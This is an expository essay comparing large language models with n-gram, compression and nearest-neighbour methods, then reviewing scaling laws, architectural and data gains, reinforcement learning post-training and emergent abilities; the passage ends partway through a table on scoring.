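Developers train LLMs on far more text than most earlier language models had, so the amount of text alone might explain their new abilities. If it does, an n-gram model built from trillions of words should behave much like an LLM. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues on Google's translation team built such a model by counting sequences of up to five words in 2 trillion tokens of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on the same number of tokens 16 years later.

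The "large language model" in that title did one job inside a translation system, which Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain in a patent application with the same name. Given a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor, how well the English accounts for the French, comes from a translation model trained on documents that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. The n-gram model supplies the first factor, the probability of the English sentence on its own. For "le chat noir", the translation model might rate "the cat black" and "the black cat" about equally, but the n-gram model would give the second a higher probability because English speakers write "black cat" far more often. The n-gram model ranks sentences and cannot take instructions.

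In *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, Franz and Brants (2006) announced the public release of some of Google's counts, taken from just over a trillion words of web pages. In their sample, "initial" follows "serve as the" 5,331 times, "inspiration" 1,390 times and "input" 1,323 times. A model with only those three words of context would rank "initial" above "inspiration" whatever the rest of the document was about.

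Using more context is difficult even with a trillion words, because longer sequences seldom repeat. Google released only sequences that occurred at least 40 times. That left 1.31 billion four-word sequences but only 1.18 billion five-word ones, although a text contains more different five-word sequences than four-word ones.

Lecture slides by Dan Jurafsky use this sentence to show that a short context can leave out a verb's subject: "The computer which I had just put into the machine room on the fifth ..." A model that counts five-word sequences has to predict "crashed" from "on the fifth floor". It would need to count 15-word sequences to connect "crashed" with "computer".

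### Looking up the longest match

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the five-word limit. It uses an index instead of a stored table of counts. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the list, and their positions in the list give the count. In a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even for a phrase of 1,000 tokens. The full index covers 5 trillion tokens.

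To predict the next token, the program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the indexed text. Suppose the text has three sentences: "The capital of France is Paris", "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and "The road to Madrid is long". The prompt is "Most people know the capital of Spain is". Ignoring capital letters, the program backs off like this:

| End of the prompt | Occurrences in the text |
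|---|---|
| most people know the capital of Spain is | 0 |
| people know the capital of Spain is | 0 |
| know the capital of Spain is | 0 |
| the capital of Spain is | 1 |

It stops at the fourth row and applies the usual formula:

P(Madrid) = C(the capital of Spain is Madrid) / C(the capital of Spain is) = 1/1

"Madrid" gets a probability of 1 and every other word gets 0. If the prompt is instead "The capital of Spain, as most people know, is", the longest match is the single word "is", which occurs three times, so "Paris", "Madrid" and "long" each get 1/3. The correct next word is the same for both prompts, but the inserted clause separates "Spain" from the end of the second one.

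Liu and colleagues shorten the context only when it doesn't appear in the indexed text, whereas most n-gram programs also shorten it when it appears but is never followed by the candidate word. With Liu and colleagues' method, the probabilities add up to 1 without further adjustment, but many words get a probability of zero. A single zero makes perplexity infinite, so they measured the index's accuracy instead.

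### How often the longest match is right

The researchers indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, books, emails and computer code, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They tested 50 documents from each of the Pile's sources and counted a prediction as correct if the actual next token was given a probability above 0.5. Predictions from the longest match were correct for 47% of tokens, compared with 29% for a five-token model built from the same text.

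Longer matches were more reliable. Accuracy was above 75% when at least 15 tokens matched, but the median match was only six tokens long. For just over half of the test tokens, the index contained only one continuation, which was right 75% of the time. Accuracy on the remaining tokens must therefore have been no more than about 20%.

Liu and colleagues found that the index was good at completing words and phrases, such as the later tokens of "hippopotamus", the "in" after "born", or the rest of "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It was poor at predicting tokens that require recalling a fact, such as the first token of a name. Completing "Trinity" after "Tr" is mostly spelling, but choosing Trinity over another college depends on who the sentence is about, and that person's name may be too far back in the text for the index to match.

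They also mention evidence that the method can greatly outperform Llama 2 70B on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because lookup can retrieve a fact if the question uses the same words as the text. LAMA consists largely of short fill-in-the-blank sentences, and one like "The capital of Spain is" may well occur word for word in a very large collection.

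### Combining the index with an LLM

Liu and colleagues also blended the index's probabilities with those of an LLM, using the same kind of weighted average as Smart Compose. They gave the index a separate weight for cases where it contained only one continuation. Blending in an index of 1.8 trillion tokens lowered Llama 2 70B's perplexity on the Pile's test documents from 4.65 to 3.95. This is a 15% drop, which they report as a 19% improvement because they measure it against the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1. With the index, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reached 4.42, better than the 70-billion-parameter version without it.

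The blend works because the two methods fail on different tokens. Even where Llama 2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the index predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that adding an n-gram model to a transformer barely helped, but they had much less text to count. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the benefit grew by a roughly constant amount each time they doubled the indexed text. But at seven bytes per token, an index of 1.8 trillion tokens takes up about 12.6 terabytes, about 90 times as much as the parameters of Llama 2 70B at two bytes each.

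The gains were smaller on text that was new to the index. On Wikipedia articles written between April and August 2023, after the indexed collections were complete, the same blend improved Llama 2 13B by 0% to 6%, depending on the month, compared with 23% on the Pile's test documents. A more complex blend, in which a second program chose the weight for each token, gained 3% to 20% on the new articles. The Pile's test documents came from the same sources as much of the indexed text, and Liu and colleagues found that nearly all the improvement came from text of the same type as the test.

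The blend was also unsuitable for writing. In preliminary experiments, the index sometimes predicted a completely irrelevant token, and the text then went off topic because a program that writes has to continue from its own mistakes. Perplexity tests don't reveal this weakness because the program predicts each token from what a person wrote before it, so one bad prediction does not affect the next.

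### Imitating a transformer with n-gram rules

An n-gram model that predicts human text badly may still resemble a transformer, if the transformer makes its predictions in a similar way. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how many of a transformer's predictions simple n-gram counts can reproduce.

Nguyen's 378 rules use up to the last seven tokens. Each rule can keep a token, drop it, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows those three words, and another counts what follows "the dog". A third counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog", so it also includes what follows "the furry dog" and "the brown dog". For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer agreed on the most probable token.

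One transformer had 160 million parameters and learned from simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Another had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from Wikipedia. The first three rows of the table show how often each method agreed with the transformer's top choice. The last row shows how often that choice was the actual next token.

| | Stories (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed backoff rule | 57 | 44 |
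| Best ordinary n-gram rule, chosen for each token | 65 | 53 |
| Best of all 378 rules, chosen for each token | 79 | 68 |
| Transformer's accuracy | 70 | 55 |

In one story about a character called Roxy, the transformer predicted "play" after "loved to", but the next word was "climb". The closest rule, which counted the words that followed the sequence of a full stop, any word and "loved to", also predicted "play".

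Nguyen got the 79% and 68% by choosing the rule after looking at the transformer's prediction, and choosing afterwards can produce a lot of agreement by itself. If ten people guess a coin toss at random, at least one of them will be right in 1,023 tosses out of 1,024 on average, but this doesn't help anyone predict the toss. The match is not just luck, because Nguyen's rules overlap much more than independent guesses do, and the best rule's probabilities moved closer to the transformer's as the rules became more complex. Even so, only the fixed backoff rule in the first row could make predictions without the transformer, and it agreed with the transformer much less often.

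Nguyen therefore says that the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule the transformer will follow, and why.

Early in training, the transformer's predictions became more like those of rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from those rules but kept getting closer to rules with six or seven tokens of context. The transformer therefore seems to go through an n-gram-like stage first, which supports some continuity between the two kinds of model.

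Nguyen also compared three sizes of transformer on the stories. Increasing the size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 63% to 67% after one pass through the training text. But agreement with the best rule stayed at about 78%, so this measure did not detect the larger model's improvement. Nguyen thinks it is clear that current LLMs go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a rhyming thirty-line poem about mathematics. The rules also do not cover in-context learning, since they use only the statistics of the training text.

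### Compression and the Lempel-Ziv proposal

Like n-gram models, other older methods might benefit from an LLM's resources. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi proposes an experiment with Lempel-Ziv, the compression method behind programs such as gzip.

Compression and prediction are closely related. An efficient code uses about −log₂ q bits for a text with probability q, so likely texts get short codes. The conversion also works in the other direction. If ℓ(x) is the number of bits that a compression program needs for the text x, then the probability that the next symbol is a is

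P(a | x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xa))

If adding an "e" makes the compressed text one bit longer, "e" has a probability of 1/2, while a "z" that adds ten bits has a probability of 1/1,024. Perplexity also converts to bits, and Llama 2 70B's score of 4.65 is about 2.2 bits per token.

In the version that Shalizi describes, Lempel-Ziv builds a dictionary as it reads. At each step it takes the shortest string that is not yet in the dictionary and adds it. It divides "ababababa" into

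a, b, ab, aba, ba

Every entry after the first two is an earlier entry plus one symbol. The fourth, "aba", is the third entry plus "a", so the program can store it as a number and a letter. As entries get longer, repetitive text takes up less and less space.

Shalizi wants someone to write a "Large Lempel-Ziv" with as much memory for its dictionary as an LLM has for its parameters. The program would read the LLM's training text once, and a chatbot would then use the program's probabilities in place of the neural network's. For a very wide class of sources, the number of bits Lempel-Ziv uses per symbol provably approaches the lowest that any method can achieve as the text gets longer. Shalizi therefore expects the two systems to have similar perplexities, although he acknowledges that even the whole web may be too little text for Lempel-Ziv to get near that minimum.

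Shalizi is more interested in how Large Lempel-Ziv and an LLM would compare in other ways. If Large Lempel-Ziv could also answer questions and follow examples in a prompt, that would be strong evidence that LLMs get these abilities mainly from their training text. If it predicted text as well as an LLM but could not do these things, the abilities would have to come from the way the network generalises. The fairest comparison would be with an LLM without post-training because, as Shalizi admits, Large Lempel-Ziv would be harder to train on human feedback than a neural network.

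The closest thing to this experiment that Shalizi has seen is *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), in which Grégoire Delétang and colleagues compared LLMs with existing compression programs. But they used ordinary gzip, which looks for repetitions only within about the last 32 kilobytes. Gzip also starts each file with no stored text, while an LLM starts with what it learned in training. Gzip could therefore do much worse than an LLM even if a large, trained Lempel-Ziv model were as good as the LLM.

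### Nearest-neighbour language models

Another approach, which Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues used in their 2020 nearest-neighbour language model, is to look for passages that are similar to the prompt instead of identical. For every position in a text, their system stores the vector a neural network computes for the preceding text, together with the token that came next. To make a prediction, it finds the stored vectors closest to the current one, raises the probability of the tokens that followed them, and blends the result with the network's own prediction. It could match "The capital of Spain, as most people know, is" with "The capital of Spain is" if the network gives them similar vectors.

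Shalizi considers it very suggestive that this improved the network's predictions, since he sees LLMs as a form of information retrieval, though he also points to a follow-up by Xu and colleagues in 2023 that found complications. Liu and colleagues compared published results for this method with their own index. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had learned only from public-domain text, and which therefore had a lot to gain from extra material. These are its perplexities on two sources:

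| | Wikipedia | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 26.60 | 19.56 |
| With nearest neighbours | 20.62 | 8.56 |
| With the longest-match index | 15.30 | 6.31 |

The index did better, but it had 360 billion tokens to search, while the nearest-neighbour systems had between 45 million and 1.2 billion. The comparison therefore does not show which method would do better with the same amount of text.

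Nearest-neighbour models give the continuity view some support, because they show that a neural network can predict better by retrieving stored examples. They are weaker evidence that older methods could match LLMs with enough text, because the network determines which contexts count as similar. Without it, the system would need another measure of similarity, and finding a good one is much of the difficulty that n-gram models never overcame.

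### Why good predictions can leave abilities missing

Correctly predicting nearly half of all tokens does not show that a program is halfway to being an LLM, because much of what anyone writes consists of common phrases and the ends of words, which a lookup can predict however the writer chose them. The 47% figure is for text written by people, and it doesn't imply that they looked up half of their words. When Liu and colleagues ran the same test on text generated by Llama 2 and other models, the overall agreement was similar.

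An average over tokens can also hide complete failure at the task that matters. If an email of 100 tokens lists the items on a bill and uses three tokens for the total, a program that cannot add can still score 97% by predicting everything except the total.

GPT-3's arithmetic allows a more direct comparison between lookup and an LLM using the same text. Brown and colleagues found hardly any of their three-digit additions in GPT-3's training text, so a longest-match index of that text would rarely contain the sum in the prompt. Given "347 + 286 =", it would probably match only "286 =" or less and return the answer to a different sum. Copies of the sum in another form would not help, because the index only finds text that matches the prompt exactly.

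Invented words cause the same problem. GPT-3 could use the word "screeg" once the prompt had defined it. No n-gram in the training text could contain a word that researchers had just made up, so an index could match only the words after it, and the definition would not affect the prediction. Indexing more text would add more sums and more words, but the program would still ignore any part of the prompt outside the match.

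A program that can only count exact sequences therefore does not gain these abilities, even from trillions of tokens. This does not show that the transformer's design is necessary, because the two methods also use very different amounts of computing power. Liu and colleagues indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on a single machine without graphics processors, whereas developers use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a large LLM on a comparable amount of text.

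## Whether scale alone explains the difference

Today's LLMs differ from early neural language models in more than computing power. Developers also found more and better text, replaced LSTMs with transformers, and added post-training. Researchers usually compare these changes by how much computing power each one saves.

### Scaling laws

As developers enlarge a transformer and train it on more text, its loss falls predictably. Loss is the average penalty per token for imperfect predictions. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to many training runs:

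L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word is not completely predictable. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by a given factor always shrinks its term by the same proportion. Ten times as many parameters cut the second term by 54%, and ten times as many tokens cut the third by 48%.

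Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations. Its parameter term in the formula is 0.06 and its data term is 0.25, so it was limited mainly by too little training text. A model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens would have taken the same amount of computation, and its two terms would add up to 0.27 instead of 0.31.

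In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an earlier scaling law, under which model size should grow faster than the amount of training text. With 100 times as much computing power, a developer following it would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's group recommended roughly ten times as many of each. Their advice became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

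### Compute-equivalent gains

Researchers can use scaling laws to measure how much a new method improves on an old one. If the new method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach the loss that the old one reached with 10²¹, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated this gain from the historical record. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

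effective N = N × e^(a × years since the start)

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports this as an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. The computing power developers used for training grew about ten million times over the same years, so Ho and colleagues concluded that it had contributed even more than better methods.

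Their formula assumes that progress in a given year helps small and large models equally. They also tried versions in which the exponents of the scaling law differed or changed over time. Some of these fitted the data almost as well, so they could not tell from the historical record whether the assumption was right. Laboratories with better methods may also have had more computing power, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The published estimates Ho collected, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

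### LSTMs and transformers with the same computing power

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments instead of relying on historical records. They took a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time. A better way of rescaling the numbers inside the network had the same effect as using 1.87 times the computing power, a better method of adjusting the parameters 1.67 times, and a better way of encoding word order 1.44 times. Several other changes made little difference.

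These gains do not simply multiply. Based on the separate tests, undoing four of the improvements together should have erased a 3.55-fold gain, but it erased only a 1.33-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

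This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the researchers looked for improvements that grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same kind of web text and fitted a power law to the best results for each design. In these power laws, C is the number of training operations and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid.

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

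LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster because its exponent is larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. If the curves are extended to the training budgets of 2017, the LSTM would need about 77 times as much. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so most of the faster improvement came with the original design rather than later refinements.

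Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to a typical large budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The first two changes make up 88% of the total, and both give larger gains at larger compute budgets. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together might reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

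None of their models had as many as 30 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They fitted the curves to runs that started at 10¹⁶ operations, and the 2023 budget is about a million times that, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of between 485 and 35,860 times, and another way of making the same change gives a range from 17 to more than two million. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in each case, but the total is very uncertain.

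The LSTM may also have had a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on how to scale LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The LSTM's training signal also reached back only 32 tokens. But they trained both designs on passages of just 128 tokens, which gave the transformer little chance to benefit from distant context.

### Why computing power and design share the credit

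An invented example shows what different exponents imply. Suppose that loss, after subtracting the unavoidable part, falls as C^−0.05 for an old design and as C^−0.06 for a new one. The new design needs C′ operations to match the old one, where

C′^−0.06 = C^−0.05, so C′ = C^(5/6)

To match the old design when it uses 10¹⁸ operations, the new one needs 10¹⁵, or 1,000 times fewer. When the old design uses 10²⁴, the new one needs 10²⁰, or 10,000 times fewer. The new design is the same in both cases, and the savings grow only because the amount of computation is larger.

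Now suppose that a developer moves from the old design at 10¹⁸ operations to the new one at 10²⁴. These are the losses along the way:

| | 10¹⁸ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| New design | 0.083 | 0.036 |

If the developer increases the budget and then changes the architecture, the larger budget accounts for 56% of the improvement, measured logarithmically. If the architecture changes first, the same budget increase accounts for 67%. Both orders begin and end with the same systems, so neither figure is the correct one. The improvement cannot be divided between scale and architecture when each makes the other more effective.

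Whether models appear to become more efficient can depend on what they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design, which runs only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Compute-equivalent gains also leave out training time. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer can process every position in a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Even if an LSTM trained with a few hundred times as many operations could match a transformer, training it might take unreasonably long.

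### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text throughout, so they could not measure the effect of better data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han varied both the text and the recipe for building the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published transformer recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the earliest text came from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The most recent text came from much larger web crawls, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful pages.

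The researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, well short of the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give.

This doesn't contradict the finding about LSTMs, because all of Patel and Han's models were transformers. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter more for small models, which have little room for useless text. They think better recipes probably helped mainly by keeping the calculations stable and within the available memory, which made very large training runs possible. A small experiment cannot detect that benefit.

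Developers in 2007 had nothing like today's text filtering, so the results from Brants and colleagues' n-gram model do not show the effect of better text. But cleaner text would not have extended the model's five-word limit.

### From human ratings to checkable answers

The scaling laws and gains described above all concern pretraining, but much of what users notice in an LLM comes from post-training. OpenAI showed its importance in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. OpenAI first trained the model on sample answers, then trained a second network to predict how people would rank its responses, and used that network's scores as a reward in further training. Human evaluators preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

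The more recent method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which became widely known through DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it keeps the earlier training objective but replaces the network that predicts human ratings with a program that checks the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of checker, including a program that checks answers to mathematics problems, a compiler, a set of software tests and a proof checker.

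In a common version, called GRPO, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. A correct one gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. The training program then calculates each solution's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and the tokens of the incorrect ones less probable. Nobody has to write a solution for the model to copy. But if all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

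The analysis firm SemiAnalysis says in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's leading models came from post-training rather than from more pretraining. Scale would still be relevant, because OpenAI also greatly increased the computing power it used for reinforcement learning.

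### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A model that scores better after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability, or it may just be using one more reliably. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the second case elicitation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training could find the ideal balance between reward and penalty for each problem, the result would be

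new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.2, a correct solution gains a factor of 148 over an incorrect one. A solution that had a probability of 1% would rise to 60%, while one with a probability of zero would stay at zero. In practice, though, all problems share the same parameters, so what a network learns from one problem can make it better at others.

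Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A base model that can solve a problem but rarely does will therefore catch up with the trained model as k grows.

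In the study, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when allowed a single attempt, but the base models solved more when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

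Yue and colleagues contrasted reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often reduces the range of problems it can solve.

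Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a base model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, especially if it has a thousand attempts. They counted a correct answer only if another LLM judged the reasoning correct too. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

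Guessing is unlikely to explain all of the earlier result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it solved, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are rare because a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues point to another group's model that kept its lead on programming problems, so results differ even in programming.

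Tests of whether models can combine skills in new ways also gave mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened individual mathematical skills but usually failed to teach models to combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures.

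### Controlled experiments in 2026

It is hard to tell whether a strategy is new to a model trained on much of the web. Several groups have therefore invented tasks and controlled what the model had learned beforehand.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model two kinds of arithmetic problem, with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. In one it had to apply a series of steps to a known number, and in the other it had to find the unknown starting number. They taught some copies of the model to work forwards, some to work backwards, and some to choose between the two at random. All the copies got about 80% of short problems right. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only copies levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%, while the copies that knew both methods learned which one suited each kind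 of problem and reached at least 95%. The researchers saw no copy invent a method it had not been taught.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, writing out every step would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to combine rules to succeed, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a".

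On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps, later began to combine them, and then reused the combinations on new problems. A second copy, trained only to imitate its own successful solutions, improved faster at first but soon levelled off. It copied any invalid steps in those solutions. Reinforcement learning also compared successes with failures and made such steps rarer.

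Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen3-4B, a pretrained LLM, to simplify logical circuits. The model correctly simplified seven of nine circuits using one kind of shortcut that it had neither seen nor needed in training.

The base models failed partly because of the length limit, and with more room they might have reached the same answers one step at a time. The new ability was a shorter procedure for reaching answers that the old rules could in principle produce. Much of mathematics advances in a similar way, though, when people turn a long derivation into a standard result they can use in one line.

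*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that the results conflict because reinforcement learning depends on the model sometimes succeeding during training, and knowing the separate skills does not guarantee that it will. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 47210 becomes 72104. The other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry, so 72104 becomes 02104. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts. Qu gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 examples of combinations before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved on a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

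| Examples of combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, then 0 | 0, then 48 | 0, then 0 |
| 100 | 6, then 45 | 55, then 98 | 5, then 31 |
| 300 | 75, then 99 | 96, then 99 | 19, then 87 |

Without examples, two of the models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. Gemma was the exception because, according to its records, it had occasionally solved six of the 2,000 training problems, which gave it enough successes to start learning from. When a model already succeeded often, as Qwen3 did after 300 examples, reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported.

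Work on larger models fits this explanation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's success over many attempts generally predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for mathematics problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they showed the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning without the solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

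The evidence now suggests that reinforcement learning can build new procedures out of skills a model already has, provided the model sometimes succeeds by chance or with help. It is unclear how far this goes in the leading systems, because the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and outsiders cannot repeat them on most leading systems, whose developers do not release the base models. There is no sharp boundary between a very rare ability and a missing one. For example, random typing would eventually produce any proof, but this would not be evidence of mathematical ability.

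### What post-training does to the word "autocomplete"

Pretraining and reinforcement learning aim at different things. Krishnamurthy and colleagues set out both objectives, which in simplified form are:

Imitation: maximise the sum of log P(given response | prompt)

Reinforcement learning: maximise the average reward of the model's own responses

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the answer is five. If 70% of the replies in some training text say ten cents, a perfect predictor of that text would give the wrong answer a probability of 70%, because its task is to match what people wrote. Reinforcement learning with a checker gives "ten cents" no reward however often people write it, so training moves the probability towards "five cents".

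After such training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate how a typical text continues. The model still produces one token at a time, much as a phone keyboard suggests one word at a time, so "autocomplete" fairly describes how it generates text. The word also fits the objective of pretraining, which supplies most of the skills that reinforcement learning works with. But only the base model is trained solely to predict what people would write next, so that objective does not show that current LLMs cannot reason.

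## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

Scaling laws predict a model's average loss well, but they are poor at predicting when it will manage a particular task. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Accuracy was below 1% in versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% in the full model. They compared this difference in predictability to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

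A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called abilities like this one "emergent" because only larger models have them and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On their graphs, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. They call this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as boiling.

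One of their examples is the test GPT-3 had failed, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective caused the failure. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. But the size needed to beat chance can differ between models. A PaLM with 62 billion parameters did so on 14 tasks where neither GPT-3 nor a LaMDA model with 137 billion had. Wei and colleagues suggest that one reason is better training data and another is that PaLM processes numbers digit by digit.

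### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it has the same chance p of getting each token right, and the errors are independent, then

P(all ten right) = p¹⁰

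| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

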